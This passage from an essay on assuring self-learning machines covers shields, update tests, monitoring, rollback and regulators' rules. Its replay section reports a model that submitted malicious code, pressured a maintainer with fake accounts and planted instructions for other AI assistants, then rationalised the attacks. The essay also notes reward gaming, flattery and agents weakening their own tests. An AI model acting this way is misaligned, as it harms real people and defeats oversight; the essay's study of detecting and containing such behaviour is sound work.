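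They could instead test the learning procedure, which stays the same while the decision rule changes. Each trial would be one robot's first six months in an office, with its learning switched on throughout. If 3,000 robots completed their trials without going wrong, the testers could again put a limit of about 0.1% on the share of robots that go wrong in their first six months. This restores the third premise, but it requires 3,000 offices, or simulated offices whose inhabitants react and change their minds as real people do. It also requires the robots to learn separately. If the manufacturer pools all its customers' reactions to train one shared model, the whole fleet counts as a single trial because its robots share one history.

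### The objection that the world changes too

Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed machines are not safer than ones that keep changing. They accept that engineers can test a fixed machine at length and record its faults before release. But the conditions it was tested for change, so its behaviour gets worse or people have to step in, and both carry risks. If they are right, test results also become outdated for fixed machines.

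They identify four sources of change, which the office robot also faces: the machine's own actions, outside changes to its surroundings, new goals, and situations its training never covered. Lyft's matching system, for example, changes its own surroundings, because sending a driver to a rider alters which matches are possible next. New situations include rare disasters, which a machine may treat as impossible because it has never experienced one.

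Behdin and colleagues give a small demonstration using a pendulum whose joint rusts. As friction builds up, a controller with a fixed rule eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

The objection holds for the second premise. A fixed robot that announces parcels aloud may have passed every test with the old team, but it will annoy the new team every day. The same arithmetic also applies. If changes in the office shift the probability of any outcome by up to 0.1 percentage points a week, the upper limit for a fixed robot is 10.1% after 100 weeks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work that treats a new system in an old setting and an old system in a new setting as parallel cases. In both, the assessor needs evidence that failures are no more likely than before.

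However, a learning robot works in the same changing office. If it also updates itself once a week, with the same limit on each update, the limit after 100 weeks is 20.1%, because changes in the office and in the robot both count. Behdin and colleagues would reply that the two don't simply add up, since learning is meant to compensate for what has changed. It often does, as with the pendulum. But an owner who wants to rely on this needs evidence that the robot's own learning compensates, and the March tests provide none.

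The owner of a fixed machine can also keep the old evidence and add to it. When a new team moves onto the third floor, the owner has to find out how the fixed robot behaves around that team, but what they already know about its behaviour on the fourth floor still holds. A learning robot may behave differently on the fourth floor because of what it learned from the new team, so the owner has to check it there again too.

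Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how well a machine behaves with how well anyone can know how it behaves. Suppose a fixed robot's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2% over a year, while a learning robot's stays at 0.5% but its owner can only show that it is below 10%. The people in the office would be better off with the learning robot. But a hospital choosing a robot for its wards in advance can't know this, and might reasonably choose the one whose faults it can measure. Behdin and colleagues argue mainly about performance. On whether good performance can be shown, they quote Lyft's engineers, who found that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult" and tested their own algorithm extensively against the old method on live traffic before releasing it worldwide.

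Their case is also weakest where manners are concerned, because it depends on trustworthy rewards, and the office robot gets few of them.

A learning machine's updates are easier to track than changes in the setting where it works. An engineer can log every update and can stop the updates altogether, but nobody can log or stop a gradual change in what forty people find rude. Because of such changes, one round of tests can't show that even a fixed machine will remain acceptable indefinitely. The two cases still differ, because a fixed machine's test results go out of date only as fast as the setting changes, and the parts of the setting that stay the same don't need testing again.

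### Replaying a fixed model's failure

A fixed machine can still behave unacceptably. AISI ran its simulated exercises because of a real incident in July 2026, when it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model was fixed in these tests because the summaries it wrote of its own progress were used only for the current task.

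In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general releases were off.

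The assurance argument applies to bad results as well as good ones. Nine runs in 43 is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the same version would probably do something similar in about 11% to 35% of further runs under the same conditions. This prediction depends on the version staying the same.

A fixed version also lets researchers investigate an incident afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the July run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and had the model's usual software condense it into a summary. They then edited the summary, as if the model had found different facts earlier, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program made up realistic replies to its commands, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked directly whether the maintainer was a real person and whether an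 attack was within the rules.

During the July run, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. This may have been an honest mistake, in which case better information should have stopped the attack. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With about four of them, the model, when asked, usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

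So a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They think training that rewards finishing tasks may be the cause, but they had no access to its details.

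In the replay, the researchers put seven models in the same position. Six of them, including Mythos 5.1, often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people.

Because the researchers could rerun the same model and change only the summary, they could attribute a difference in its behaviour to the edit. If Mythos 5 had been learning in operation and nobody had saved the July version, they would have had to test a later one. The results on the 100 exercises, 60% for Mythos 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, suggest how misleading that could be. An investigator with only the later model and those exercises might have dismissed the July attack as a one-off.

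A learning machine's failure can be studied in the same way only if its owner kept a copy of everything that made up its decision rule at the time, including its notes, tools and workflow as well as its weights. Nobody could study MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer's character, in this way because it has since been deleted.

A replay has limits even with the right version. The investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, which may not reflect what drove the models' behaviour. The findings also come only from cybersecurity exercises. Investigators learn little from a replay if the model realises it is in one. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

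## Limits, tests and monitoring for a machine that keeps learning

The office robot keeps learning, so its March tests are poor evidence of how it will behave when it makes deliveries in June. Its owner can put a fixed limit on what any version may do, test each change before it takes effect, or monitor the robot while it works and withdraw a version that goes wrong. All three protect people from physical injury better than from rude behaviour.

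### Shielding the office robot

A *runtime limit* is a fixed check outside the learning part of a machine that blocks or replaces specified actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call theirs a shield. A program computes it before the machine starts to learn. For the office robot, the work would go like this:

1. The designer writes a rule that a program can check. "Keep one metre away from people" won't quite do, because a person can walk right up to a robot parked in a corner. The designer could require instead that the robot stands still whenever anybody is within one metre.
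2. The designer describes roughly how the surroundings can behave. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre a second, decides twice a second and takes half a second to brake, rolling another 0.25 metres. People may walk towards it at up to 1.5 metres a second.
3. A program treats the robot and the people as opponents in a game and finds every position from which the robot can keep the rule whatever the people do. If the robot carries on for half a second, the gap can shrink by 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 metres. If it then brakes, the gap can shrink by another 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 metre. Carrying on is therefore safe only if the nearest person is at least 3.25 metres away.
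4. The shield applies this result to every move, and the robot learns whatever it likes within it.

The shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the learner can rank several actions, such as "carry on, slow down, stop", and the shield picks the first safe one.

The guarantee for this one rule doesn't depend on what the robot has learned, so a version that finished training last night gets the same protection as the one that engineers tested in March. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation that nothing could then prevent.

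Both results hold only if the sensors detect everyone and the surroundings behave as the designer described them. If the description doesn't cover a child running at 3 metres a second, the guarantee no longer holds when one appears. The designer could allow for running children, but the robot would then have to stop whenever anybody was within 4.75 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy corridor.

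Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings: a robot on a grid, a car driving round a block, a submarine game and a hot water tank. The shielded learners kept to their rules, performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and, in most cases, learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. But these settings had simple dynamics, and for the grids the researchers had an exact description of the surroundings, which nobody has for an office.

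The shield has to stay on after the learning has settled. If the learner receives no penalty for a blocked action, it may keep proposing that action indefinitely, since the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Even after a year without accidents, removing the shield could be unsafe, because the shield may be what prevented them.

### Why rudeness needs a judge

A shield cannot enforce "Do not be rude" directly, because no sensor measures rudeness the way a distance sensor measures distance. The designer can replace it with narrower rules, such as not speaking to anyone who has a phone at their ear and not entering a room with a "meeting in progress" sign. A shield can enforce these rules about as well as the rule about distance if the robot recognises phones and signs, but they cover only the kinds of rudeness that someone anticipated.

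The designer could cover the rest by training a model to judge whether each proposed action is rude, but the limit would then be only as good as that model. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 actions the robot proposes are rude, and the model blocks 90% of the rude actions and 5% of the polite ones. It would block 18 rude actions and let two through, but it would also block 49 polite ones, so nearly three quarters of the actions it blocked would be polite.

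The two that get through are a bigger problem in a machine that keeps learning. If the judge always misses one kind of rudeness that saves time, such as rolling up silently behind people, the robot can learn to do it on every delivery. In the experiments on user ratings, the language model that learned to talk users out of making bookings exploited a gap of this kind in its judge.

Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*, worked out how much a learned part can loosen a formal check. They studied software that simulates its possible settings before adopting one. To save time, a learned predictor first discards the unpromising settings. The expected error of the final result is then the predictor's error plus the simulation's. They use a standard limit on how far the predictor's average squared error in use can differ from its error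 in training:

δ = range × √((d × (ln(2m/d) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / m)

Here m is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the predictor is, η is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and the range is the difference between the largest and smallest possible squared errors. With 1,000 examples, a simple predictor with nine inputs (d = 10) and η at 5%, δ is about a quarter of the range. That is a worst case, and real predictors usually do much better. Even this loose limit assumes that situations in use come from the same source as the training examples. When a new team moves onto the third floor, that assumption no longer holds for a judge trained on the old team's reactions.

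The designer could retrain the judge on the new team's reactions, but the judge would then also keep changing, and earlier tests of it would go out of date.

The guarantees for the rescue robot designed by Lestingi and colleagues also depend on a learned prediction of who will help. Computing a strategy took less than 0.15 seconds on average for decisions about a single person and about 2.25 seconds in the most complex cases, so a robot could do this before many of its decisions, but not in the instant before a collision. The researchers leave requirements based on norms, rather than safety, to future work.

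### Testing a change before the machine adopts it

An *update test* is a test that a changed decision rule must pass before it is allowed to act. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, described learning programs with such a test built in. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where anything above zero is unacceptable, and an accepted risk δ. The program must then satisfy

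P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

or in words: the chance that whatever it returns is acceptable must be at least 1 − δ. It splits its data in two. With one part it looks for a promising change, and with the other it tests that change. If the test doesn't give enough confidence, the program returns "no solution found", and a machine in use simply keeps its old rule. Because the program chose the change without looking at the test data, it couldn't have picked one that merely suits those data.

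When the program learns to make a series of decisions, it can run the test on records from the old rule, before the new rule acts on anyone. Suppose the office robot used to speak on half its deliveries, and people objected to 4% of those and 1% of the silent ones. The new rule would have it speak on 80% of deliveries. The test therefore counts each old delivery with speech 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each silent one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times, and estimates that people would object to 3.4% of deliveries under the new rule. If objections must not rise above the old overall rate of 2.5%, the robot rejects the change.

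Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, whose insulin doses a program could adjust. In 200 trials, a standard learning program often proposed changes that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The program with the test never proposed such changes, and it found safe improvements using one to five months of data. The demonstration is convincing, but low blood sugar can be measured with a meter. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework does not address behaviour the user never considered. For example, an owner who tests only for complaints won't find out that the machine blocks the night cleaner's way under the new rule.

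Reweighting old records also works only for actions the robot sometimes took under the old rule. If the robot has never sent messages, it has no records to use in estimating how people would react to them.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of reweighting to decide how far a new rule may depart from a safe old one. The method limits how many times more likely any action may be under the new rule than under the old one, and uses the old rule's record to choose the highest limit that keeps expected harm within the owner's stated tolerance. When the machine picks an action that exceeds the limit, it discards that action and picks again.

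Limiting the ratio prevents changes that KL divergence can miss. When the robot became ten times as likely to park across the fire exit, the KL divergence was small, but the increase would have exceeded a limit of three times.

Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on medical question answering, on programs that choose which data to collect, and on the design of biological molecules. With molecules, a moderate limit improved the results because the program wasted fewer attempts on impossible designs. Their guarantee covers average harm, so all the harm could still fall on one person. It also assumes that the surroundings stay the same.

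### The price of testing again and again

A test with a 5% risk of passing a bad version is reasonable for a single update. If the test is applied to ten bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, and with a hundred it is 99.4%.

To keep the total risk at 5% however long the robot goes on learning, the owner can make each test stricter than the one before. For example, update number i could get the error level

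0.0304 / i²

These levels add up to 5% over an endless series, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.645. A theorem in *SGM* (2025) confirms that the chance of ever accepting a bad change is at most the sum of the levels. The tests needn't be independent, but the owner must set each level before seeing that test's results.

Suppose each version has to show a failure rate below 0.1% by making a series of deliveries with no failures at all. The number of deliveries is ln(error level) / ln(0.999):

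| Update | Error level | Deliveries without a failure | Working days at 40 a day | Chance of rejecting a version that fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 3,500 | 88 | 30% |
| 10th | 0.0304% | 8,100 | 203 | 56% |
| 100th | 0.000304% | 12,700 | 318 | 72% |

The required number of deliveries grows slowly, since a test 10,000 times as strict is less than four times as long. Even so, testing the first hundred updates this way would take one robot over a million deliveries, or more than a century in one office. The last column shows that a version ten times better than the standard would probably pass the first test but fail the hundredth, so the robot would reject more and more good changes.

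To test physical safety, a manufacturer can get enough trials from simulation or a large fleet. A thousand robots that share one rule could make a million deliveries in a little over five weeks. The people who meet an untested version during its trial would still need protection, and a runtime limit is the obvious way to provide it.

With manners, the shortage is of people rather than deliveries, since repeated deliveries to the same person are not independent trials. If none of the forty people in an office objects, the first test can show only that fewer than 8.4% of people like them would object, and the hundredth only that fewer than 27% would. (If those forty are the only people affected, the owner doesn't need statistics and can simply ask all of them, though not every night.)

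### Tests on agents that rewrite themselves

Owners can do less testing if they tolerate a few harmful changes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of harmful changes among those accepted, instead of the chance of accepting any. One harmful change is a smaller share of fifty accepted changes than of two, so their tests can become less strict as good changes accumulate. A language model's assessment of each proposed change also helps set how strict its test should be.

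They tried this on agents that revised their own instructions, memory, tools and workflow while the underlying model stayed the same. The usual practice is to accept any change that scores better on a fixed set of test questions. Under that practice, 45.59% of accepted changes were actually worse, averaged over six combinations of model and task. With the new test, the figure was 2.78%, and the agents still improved by 24.84 percentage points on average.

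This is a large improvement for agents that answer questions and write programs, which lose one point for a wrong answer. If a robot accepted a change every working night for a year, about seven of those changes would be inferior at a rate of 2.78%. That might be tolerable if all seven concerned how long the robot waits in a doorway, but not if one concerned the fire exit.

An agent may also consider several changes at once and keep the best, which makes it more likely that a bad change will look good by luck. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (2026) therefore controls the error of the decision about the whole batch, and stops testing as soon as there is enough evidence.

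All these calculations become unreliable when the people or the setting change. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), methods for repeated testing keep their stated error rate only if the data follow the same pattern throughout. An update can alter that pattern, since a robot that greets people differently may change how they react to the next version. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) corrects its tests for shifts caused by an update, and rejects an update when the result is uncertain. But the paper does not prove that the combined method is safe, because the program that proposes the updates may exploit weaknesses in the tests.

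An agent that can rewrite everything about itself could also weaken the tests applied to it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that some changes affect which later changes are evaluated at all. The test, like a shield, should therefore be kept where the machine's own updates can't reach it.

### Small losses that each pass the test

A test can work correctly every time and still let a machine get much worse. This happens when many updates each make the machine worse by too little for the owner to measure.

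Medical researchers use the term *bio-creep* for a gradual decline in quality over a series of approvals. It can happen when regulators approve each new drug for being almost as good as the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred frequently in simulations where simple policies approved successive updates to medical software.

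The remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed one. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, divide a machine's work into categories and require every category to stay close to its starting level, as well as requiring the average to improve. They prove that a category can then never fall below its starting level by more than

tolerance + 2 × estimation error

however many updates the machine accepts. If the test compares each version only with the previous one, the losses can add up until the category has lost most of its score.

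They also tested this on a language model that edited its own instructions to get better at reasoning puzzles. Without a check on each category, the model got noticeably worse at some category in 13 of 30 runs, even as its average rose. With the fixed comparison, this happened in none of 30 runs. In all 13 runs, the loss was no longer visible by the end, so inspecting only the final version would have missed it. If the office robot had behaved this way, people would have put up with a bad version for weeks, and an annual inspection would have found nothing.

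For the robot, the categories might be greetings, meetings, corridors and fire exits. The protection in each category is only as precise as the testing. With ten categories and 1,000 trials each, the estimation error for a single decision is about 5.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a category could lose up to 11.6 points on top of the tolerance. This might be good enough for greetings, but fire exits need many more trials or a shield.

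A fixed comparison, like the fixed directions in gradient projection, also protects norms that people have given up. The owner could keep March as the standard for fire exits and choose a new starting point for greetings after asking the new team. The mathematics doesn't determine which categories should keep the old standard and which should get a new one.

### Assurance that continues in use

Some evidence can be gathered only while the machine is working. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) considers factory robots that learn new jobs by watching a worker. Draft guidelines at the time for robots that share a workspace with people required the robot, the workplace and the task to be final before assessment. When a worker teaches the robot a new job during operation, there is no finished task to assess beforehand.

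An assessment would have to cover the robot's own movements as well as the worker's demonstration. In an experiment that Eder and colleagues describe, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum after watching a person do it, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because of its grip and build. A task that is safe when the worker demonstrates it may therefore be unsafe when the robot does it.

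Eder and colleagues discuss *just-in-time certification* as a direction for research, but report no trial. Engineers write the safety requirements in a form that a program can check, and the program checks the robot's behaviour as the robot adopts it. This is easier in one respect than testing before release, because the program has to check only the behaviour the robot has adopted, out of the enormous number it might have. Like shields, the method requires somebody to state the requirement exactly.

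Asaadi and colleagues did build something of this kind for their pilotless aircraft. During taxiing, their program keeps recalculating the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centre line, using the camera image, the neural network's estimates of position and heading, and the aircraft's recent movements. A separate detector flags images unlike those the network learned from, and the program then stops treating them as good evidence of where the aircraft is. The program can also forecast the probability a few moments ahead, which could give the aircraft time to react before it leaves the line.

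The researchers built and ran the program in a commercial flight simulator, under clear and overcast skies at different times of day. They suggest revising the written assurance case only between journeys, because it is meant to convince people, who can't reread an argument every second, while a program can use the number immediately. However, the neural network did not change during use, and they left the step from the number to a revised case for later work.

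The simulator supplied the aircraft's true position, so the researchers could build the calculation from cases with known answers. An office robot has no such source of correct answers about whether people found it rude. Its owner could train a program to estimate this from people's facial expressions and whether they close their doors, but would have to check the estimates by asking people, including the trainees who don't dare to complain.

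In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose approving a machine for particular uses in particular settings, with developers and regulators extending or withdrawing that approval as they learn more. Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and might come down on a robot below. The signal rarely fails in a suburb but fails more often in a city, so in a city the drone might have permission to land only on certain roofs.

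They describe testing in the laboratory, then in real places under close control, and then in ordinary use under supervision. A machine can return to an earlier stage at any time. Supervised use is meant partly to reveal whether the machine's idea of success matches its users' idea. They argue that many failures come from machines that work correctly but pursue something people didn't want, which makes their proposal more relevant to acceptability than most work on safety. The office robot might start with silent deliveries on one floor, and get permission to speak or to approach meetings only after the people there had spent some time around it. So far the proposal rests on a worked example with one drone and one robot, and nobody knows how many times a machine that learns every night would need to move between stages.

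### How quickly monitoring notices a change

A monitor can detect harm only after it has begun. Suppose people normally object to 0.4% of the robot's deliveries, and a bad update raises this to 2%. The owner sets an alarm for five or more objections in ten working days, or 400 deliveries. The alarm goes off by chance in about 2% of such periods at the normal rate, and in about 90% at the higher rate. By the end of a period at the higher rate, the robot has offended people eight times on average. If the robot learns every night, ten different versions made those deliveries, and the owner must still find out which change caused the objections.

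Eight objections are acceptable when the problem is a greeting that people dislike, but not when a robot blocks the fire exit. If it does so once in 1,000 deliveries, the owner would have only about a one in three chance of seeing it happen at all in ten days. Serious harms therefore need limits that take effect before the harm occurs.

The alarm also misses any problem that people don't report. A robot that learns to bother only people who never complain will lower the number of complaints, which will look like progress to the owner. The monitor should therefore also count signs such as people turning back when they see the robot, and the owner can interview a few randomly chosen people each month.

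### Rolling back, and what it leaves behind

*Rollback* means returning a machine to an earlier version. It requires a copy of the machine's notes, tools and workflow as well as its weights, as does replaying a failure. Anthropic's "dreaming" process makes rollback easier by keeping the old memory.

Restoring an earlier version makes sense when an update has clearly made things worse and the setting the machine works in has not changed. But the earlier version will learn from the same feedback by the same procedure, so it may well develop the same fault again. The service agent that began to hand out refunds after one high rating would need its old memory restored and its reward changed. The owner should switch the learning off until somebody has changed the reward.

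Rollback also discards whatever the machine has learned correctly since the saved version. If the robot goes back to its March version, it loses its new habit of blocking corridors, but it also forgets that the new team dislikes greetings. The March test results also don't fully apply to the new team.

Restoring an earlier version of the robot does not reverse the faulty version's effects on people. Withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update did not undo the advice it had already given users. In the office, staff who have started closing their doors may keep them closed, and the restored robot will then learn from people who are warier than they were in March. If the robot shared a tool or procedure with other machines, their copies also need correcting.

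Somebody therefore has to find the people who dealt with the bad version, tell them what went wrong and put right what they can. If the robot blocked a night cleaner's way for three weeks in June, the cleaner won't know that anyone noticed just because the software has been restored. The owner can find such people only if the robot's log records which version was running at each time and place, and where the robot stood between deliveries.

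## Who may approve the changes, and who answers for them

The simplest policy is not to let the office robot change its own decision making. Instead, the manufacturer collects people's reactions, trains a new version away from the office, has a person review it and then replaces the old one. Most makers of language models already treat their models' weights this way.

### The case for freezing and releasing again

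Freezing the robot's behaviour between versions delays learning but doesn't prevent it, since the next version can learn from everything that happened to the current one. In return, every change has a date, a test record and a person who approved it. If the robot starts approaching people silently from behind in June, its owner can ask who released that version and on what evidence.

A reviewer can also interview people whose views never reach the robot, such as a night cleaner or a trainee who is afraid to complain. If a group deliberately teaches the robot bad behaviour, as some users did with the chatbot Tay, a reviewer still has to approve the resulting changes.

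A frozen robot that offends people, however, will keep doing so until the next release. Suppose, for illustration, that people object to 0.4% of deliveries when the robot's behaviour suits the office and to 2% when it doesn't. At 40 deliveries a day, unsuitable behaviour then causes 0.64 extra objections a day.

- The frozen robot gets a new version every 60 working days, after a ten-day review. When the office's norms change, it takes 40 days on average to catch up, which costs about 26 extra objections.
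- The learning robot catches up in five days, at a cost of about three. But it updates itself on 240 nights a year, 2% of the updates are bad, and the owner takes ten days to notice each bad one. That costs about 31 extra objections a year, whether or not the norms change.

| Changes in the office's norms per year | Extra objections, frozen robot | Extra objections, learning robot |
|---|---|---|
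| 1 | 26 | 34 |
| 2 | 51 | 37 |
| 4 | 102 | 44 |

On these figures, freezing is better for an office whose norms change once a year and worse for one where they change twice. The owner can improve the frozen robot's result by changing its settings. If the new team on the third floor dislikes greetings, the facilities manager can turn them off for that floor the same afternoon. This works when somebody can name the problem and the maker has provided a setting for it, which probably covers a good share of ordinary complaints. The table also leaves out rare, serious harm, such as a robot learning to park across the fire exit, and including it would favour freezing further.

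Review can still let a bad change through. People at OpenAI reviewed the flattering version of GPT-4o and released it anyway, because users in the trial liked it. A freeze must cover the robot's notes, tools and workflow as well as its weights.

The most serious difficulty is that manners differ from office to office. A manufacturer can't release one version that suits 1,000 offices. If it trains a separate version for each office and spends half a day reviewing each one, four releases a year would take 2,000 working days. That is work for more than eight full-time reviewers, who would be judging what suits offices they had never visited.

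### Aviation: "learned" and "learning" AI

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, in effect requires developers to freeze a system before release and re-release it when they change it. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in service, from "learning" AI, which adapts during service. In the FAA's view, safety depends on whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control.

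A designer of learned AI may train an update on data recorded in flight, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often designers can update, and wants methods for checking each revision in proportion to its risk.

With learning AI, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the designer would have to provide assurance for the learning itself. The FAA doesn't say how to do this. It treats such systems as a research topic, warns that they may learn things that are inaccurate or don't generalise, and suggests that they may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. For AI in general, it recommends gaining experience where the stakes are low, such as on small drones. By that reasoning, developers could sensibly try out learning in operation on an office robot's greetings, but not on its braking.

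The FAA does not review whether a system's behaviour is socially acceptable. It places the ethical use of AI outside the roadmap's scope and the societal aspects outside its own authority. It makes an exception when unfairness also means that a system fails to do its job. Its example is a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnicities than others. The designer would have to show that the system works for all pilots. In the office, the same principle would cover a robot that can't understand some people's accents, but it would not cover rudeness from a robot that understands everyone.

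The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a similar limit in Issue 02 of its machine learning guidance, dated March 2024. The guidance covers only models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them, and explicitly excludes online learning. Taken literally, "frozen" would also describe a model with constant weights that keeps adding to its notes. Even for a frozen model, EASA expects applicants to decide which data to record in service and to set thresholds that show whether the design assumptions still hold.

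In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or not involved. The agency's announcement does not mention learning in operation, and the addition of reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean it is covered, since a maker can freeze the model after training. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, the proposal also lets systems run in "shadow operations" to gather data. In an office, a new version could run in the same way, recording what it would have done while the approved version made the deliveries. That would show how the two versions differ, but not how people would have reacted to the new one.

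EASA is separately preparing binding rules. It has proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the trade blog 120magl, lists online learning systems among the exclusions. In September 2026 the agency had yet to respond to comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A machine that keeps learning in flight therefore has no established route to approval in Europe or the United States.

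EASA goes further than the FAA on ethics. Under Issue 02, applicants should do an ethics-based assessment of any system that uses machine learning, covering topics including fairness, accountability and the well-being of society. They should also involve user representatives in the system's design and approval. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists "ethics and societal acceptance" among its themes and explains it as fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence.

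Public confidence is broader than social acceptability. The public could be confident in delivery robots in general while people on the third floor strongly dislike the one that serves them. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) presents trustworthiness as key to society's acceptance of AI, so the agency expects acceptance to follow if makers get safety and ethics right. However, aviation regulators have had little reason to examine social behaviour, because an autopilot has few opportunities to offend people.

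### Medicine: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before its maker carries them out. The maker describes the intended changes in a *predetermined change control plan* when it first applies for approval. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022.

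The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three things in a plan:

- a description of the changes
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests each change must pass and how the update reaches users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

The FDA gave an example when it proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. Software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms and misses no more emergencies than before. If a retrained version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. If that version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker still can't offer these predictions, because the plan covered reducing false alarms, not adding a new use.

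The guidance allows both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people make. The maker must state which kind it intends, and whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals. A plan can therefore in principle cover a device that learns on its own, but only if the maker has decided in advance what the device may learn and which tests it must pass. When the FDA proposed the scheme, the machine-learning software it had authorised was typically locked.

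The office robot could have a plan of this kind for its manners:

| Change | What the plan allows | Condition | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it speaks at open doors | Anything from 0% to 80%, set for each floor | Objections on that floor do not rise | Nobody, within the range |
| A note about one person's wishes | Quiet hours and where to leave parcels | The person can read and correct the note | The person concerned |
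| Sending messages, which it has never done | Nothing | A new assessment | The maker and the office |
| Entering a room with a meeting sign | Nothing | A new release | The maker |

This puts the decision close to the people who know the norm, and it avoids the need for eight full-time reviewers. But like any list written in advance, the plan covers only what its author thought of. Changes that are harmless on their own may also combine badly. For example, a robot that speaks at 80% of doors and has quiet hours for everybody who asked for them may end up doing all its talking to the few people who didn't ask.

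The FDA assesses whether a device remains safe and effective. A device's social behaviour matters to the agency only where it affects treatment, such as when nurses get so tired of false alarms that they stop responding. The agency would have no reason to object to an alarm that works correctly but upsets visiting relatives.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, argued that regulators were paying too much attention to whether an algorithm may change. Even when an algorithm is locked, the patients may come to differ from those in the training data, or the same symptoms may come to indicate a different disease. A learned program may also treat two nearly identical patients differently, whether or not it is locked. An approved, locked version can therefore give a false sense of security. They recommend that regulators put continuous monitoring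 of risks ahead of plans for future changes.

Their point about locking applies even more to manners than to medicine, since a new team can replace an office floor's norms in a week. But their remedy works less well for manners, because a hospital can often check a diagnosis later against a biopsy or the course of the illness, and politeness has no comparable test. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on freezing alone for the office robot, but it does little to justify letting the robot learn without limits.

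### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both fixed systems and those that keep learning, because it defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its specific rules on continued learning apply only to high-risk systems, which include those that sort job applicants, decide who gets credit or keep certain regulated products safe. The way a parcel robot behaves around people wouldn't make it high-risk, but its notes about staff might if the employer used them to judge how people work.

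Makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs affect the data the system learns from next. Suppose the office robot often mishears people with a certain accent, and they stop talking to it. It then gets even less practice with that accent and mishears it more.

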